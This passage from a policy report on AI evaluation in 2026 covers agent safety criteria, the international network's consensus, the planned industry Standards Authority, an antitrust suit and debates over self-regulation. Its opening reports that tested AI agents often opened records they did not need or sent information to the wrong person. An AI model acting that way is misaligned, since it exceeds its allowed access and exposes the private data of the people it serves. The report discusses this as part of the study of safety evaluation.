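None of the three agents tested was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. The agents often finished a task but opened records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong person.

The teams also fixed their criteria much as the drafter fixed the release rule. With "No sensitive information was disclosed in any email", a grader has to decide what is sensitive. The teams preferred wording such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email", where API keys are the codes that give software access to a service. The new wording no longer covers medical records or bank details, so each task needed between 5 and 15 criteria.

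The teams also left untested criteria out of the safety score. If an agent never sends an email, for example, nobody can judge whether the email would have leaked anything. But this means that an agent with ten safety criteria can break down before reaching eight of them, satisfy the other two, and score 100%, so the teams tracked how often criteria went untested. Anyone who reports that a company met all of its applicable commitments should likewise track how often commitments went untested.

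### What the 2026 consensus text settles

The network published its areas of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists eight. Evaluators should:

- state what they are testing before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its expected everyday performance, and set up the test to match
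- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this only just passes the third test of coherence. An auditor can check whether a report gives an uncertainty estimate or describes each evaluation separately, but it is harder to check whether a test was realistic enough. None of the eight points addresses what result should stop a release, so two institutes could follow all of them and give a developer opposite advice.

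Members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. They did agree that someone should test whole systems.

By July, when the members met in Seoul, several had published their own answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Canada argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding details that would help attackers. France recommends starting from the decision a test will inform and running quick tests before expensive ones. Singapore's answer deals with testing whole systems. These are the positions of individual institutes, and a developer should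 not cite any of them as the view of all ten members.

The network also completed its first joint guidance that month. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators comparing results to always score models in the same way, but allows them to vary the instructions they give each model. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the prompt that suits it best, since a badly chosen prompt makes it look less capable than it is.

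The guidance covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. The narrow scope probably made agreement possible, and new evaluators are likely to start with automated tests. But the three companies' biological thresholds depend on how much a model helps people, and the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved agents. The members plan to work on agents next.

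### From the Frontier Model Forum to a Standards Authority

Companies have tried to build common tests as well. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as evaluating biological risk, supports safety research, and since 2025 has run an agreement for members to share information about threats and weaknesses. Competitors can compare methods there, but the Forum cannot require a member to adopt a threshold, and it does not certify auditors or rule on whether a member has kept a promise.

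Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had discussed a standards body before Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed three days later that work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

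The Authority still appeared to be a plan in early December, although some accounts make it sound as if it already exists. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a launch target of late 2026 or early 2027, which has not yet passed. The companies were still considering candidates for chief executive and had not approached everyone on their list. In early December, Axios reviewed what the companies had done since Amodei's essay and mentioned no new standards body.

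According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the proposed Authority would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. That last task would make the same-case test permanent. Common qualifications for auditors would also help companies that have promised to hire an auditor under the White House Accord, though they will probably have to hire one before the Authority opens.

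The planners still disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself. Some think the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. The Authority would also decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation. According to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round. That could suit them because they would avoid the cost, but others would meanwhile write standards that might later apply to them.

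The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, and the White House told them to agree within the industry first. Unless the law requires membership, a company that dislikes a ruling can leave.

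### When agreement among rivals may be illegal

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions.

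Sam Altman of OpenAI thought companies could start without one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He has a point about tests, since companies can share a method for measuring biological risk and still decide individually when to release their models. An agreement to delay releases would remove that freedom. Agreeing on the consequences of a test result is a harder case, because if all the companies promise to hold back any model that fails, the standard begins to work like a joint limit on supply.

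American law gives some protection to standards organisations that are open, balance different interests, allow appeals and work by consensus. The protection covers the organisation, not the companies in it. A body that three developers run for themselves would have trouble meeting those conditions. Admitting smaller rivals, customers and campaign groups would strengthen its legal position and its legitimacy, but would slow its decisions.

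### Meta's case for acting alone

Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination three days after Amodei's essay. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that companies already have reason to be careful because customers will prefer models they can trust and a company whose model causes harm faces "significant liability". He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it more secure, without asking others to do so first. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* adds that he called using independent evaluators "industry best practice" and saw nothing to stop other companies from hiring them.

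This position avoids the antitrust problem. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, observes that the plaintiffs now use much the same argument as Zuckerberg against his four rivals. The position also lets companies try different safety methods, which is valuable while nobody knows which works best.

The weakness of separate action is that liability comes late. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. A settlement that large gives a company a reason to be careful, but it came many years after the products. No company could pay for a harm on the scale of a pandemic. Separate action also doesn't help a careful company whose competitor is careless, since the public and legislators may blame the whole industry. And if each company picks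 its own evaluator and test, customers can't compare the results.

### Doubts about self-regulation

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the safety rules Amodei wants written into law "regulatory capture". Like a critic of the White House Accord, he thinks the costs would fall hardest on small developers. Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. A threshold based on tested abilities would partly answer both sides, since a harmless model would need only a cheap first test, regardless of the developer's size.

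Others doubt that companies can regulate themselves at all. Stan names Bill Gates among the critics. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but he also points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheaper open models threaten their business. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to look responsive. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and have the power to order an emergency shutdown.

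The best reply comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at one another's plants. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that they did so out of self-preservation, because one operator's failure had damaged them all, and that AI companies are exposed to one another's failures in the same way. But the institute worked alongside a government regulator that could close a plant, so the example supports self-regulation more as an addition to law than as a replacement for it.

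Amodei seems to agree. On 30 November he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", although his company is helping to plan the Authority. The two positions are compatible if the Authority develops the tests and a later law makes them compulsory. Meanwhile, the Authority could check whether its standards produce consistent results by having two approved auditors assess the same model independently and publishing how often their conclusions match.
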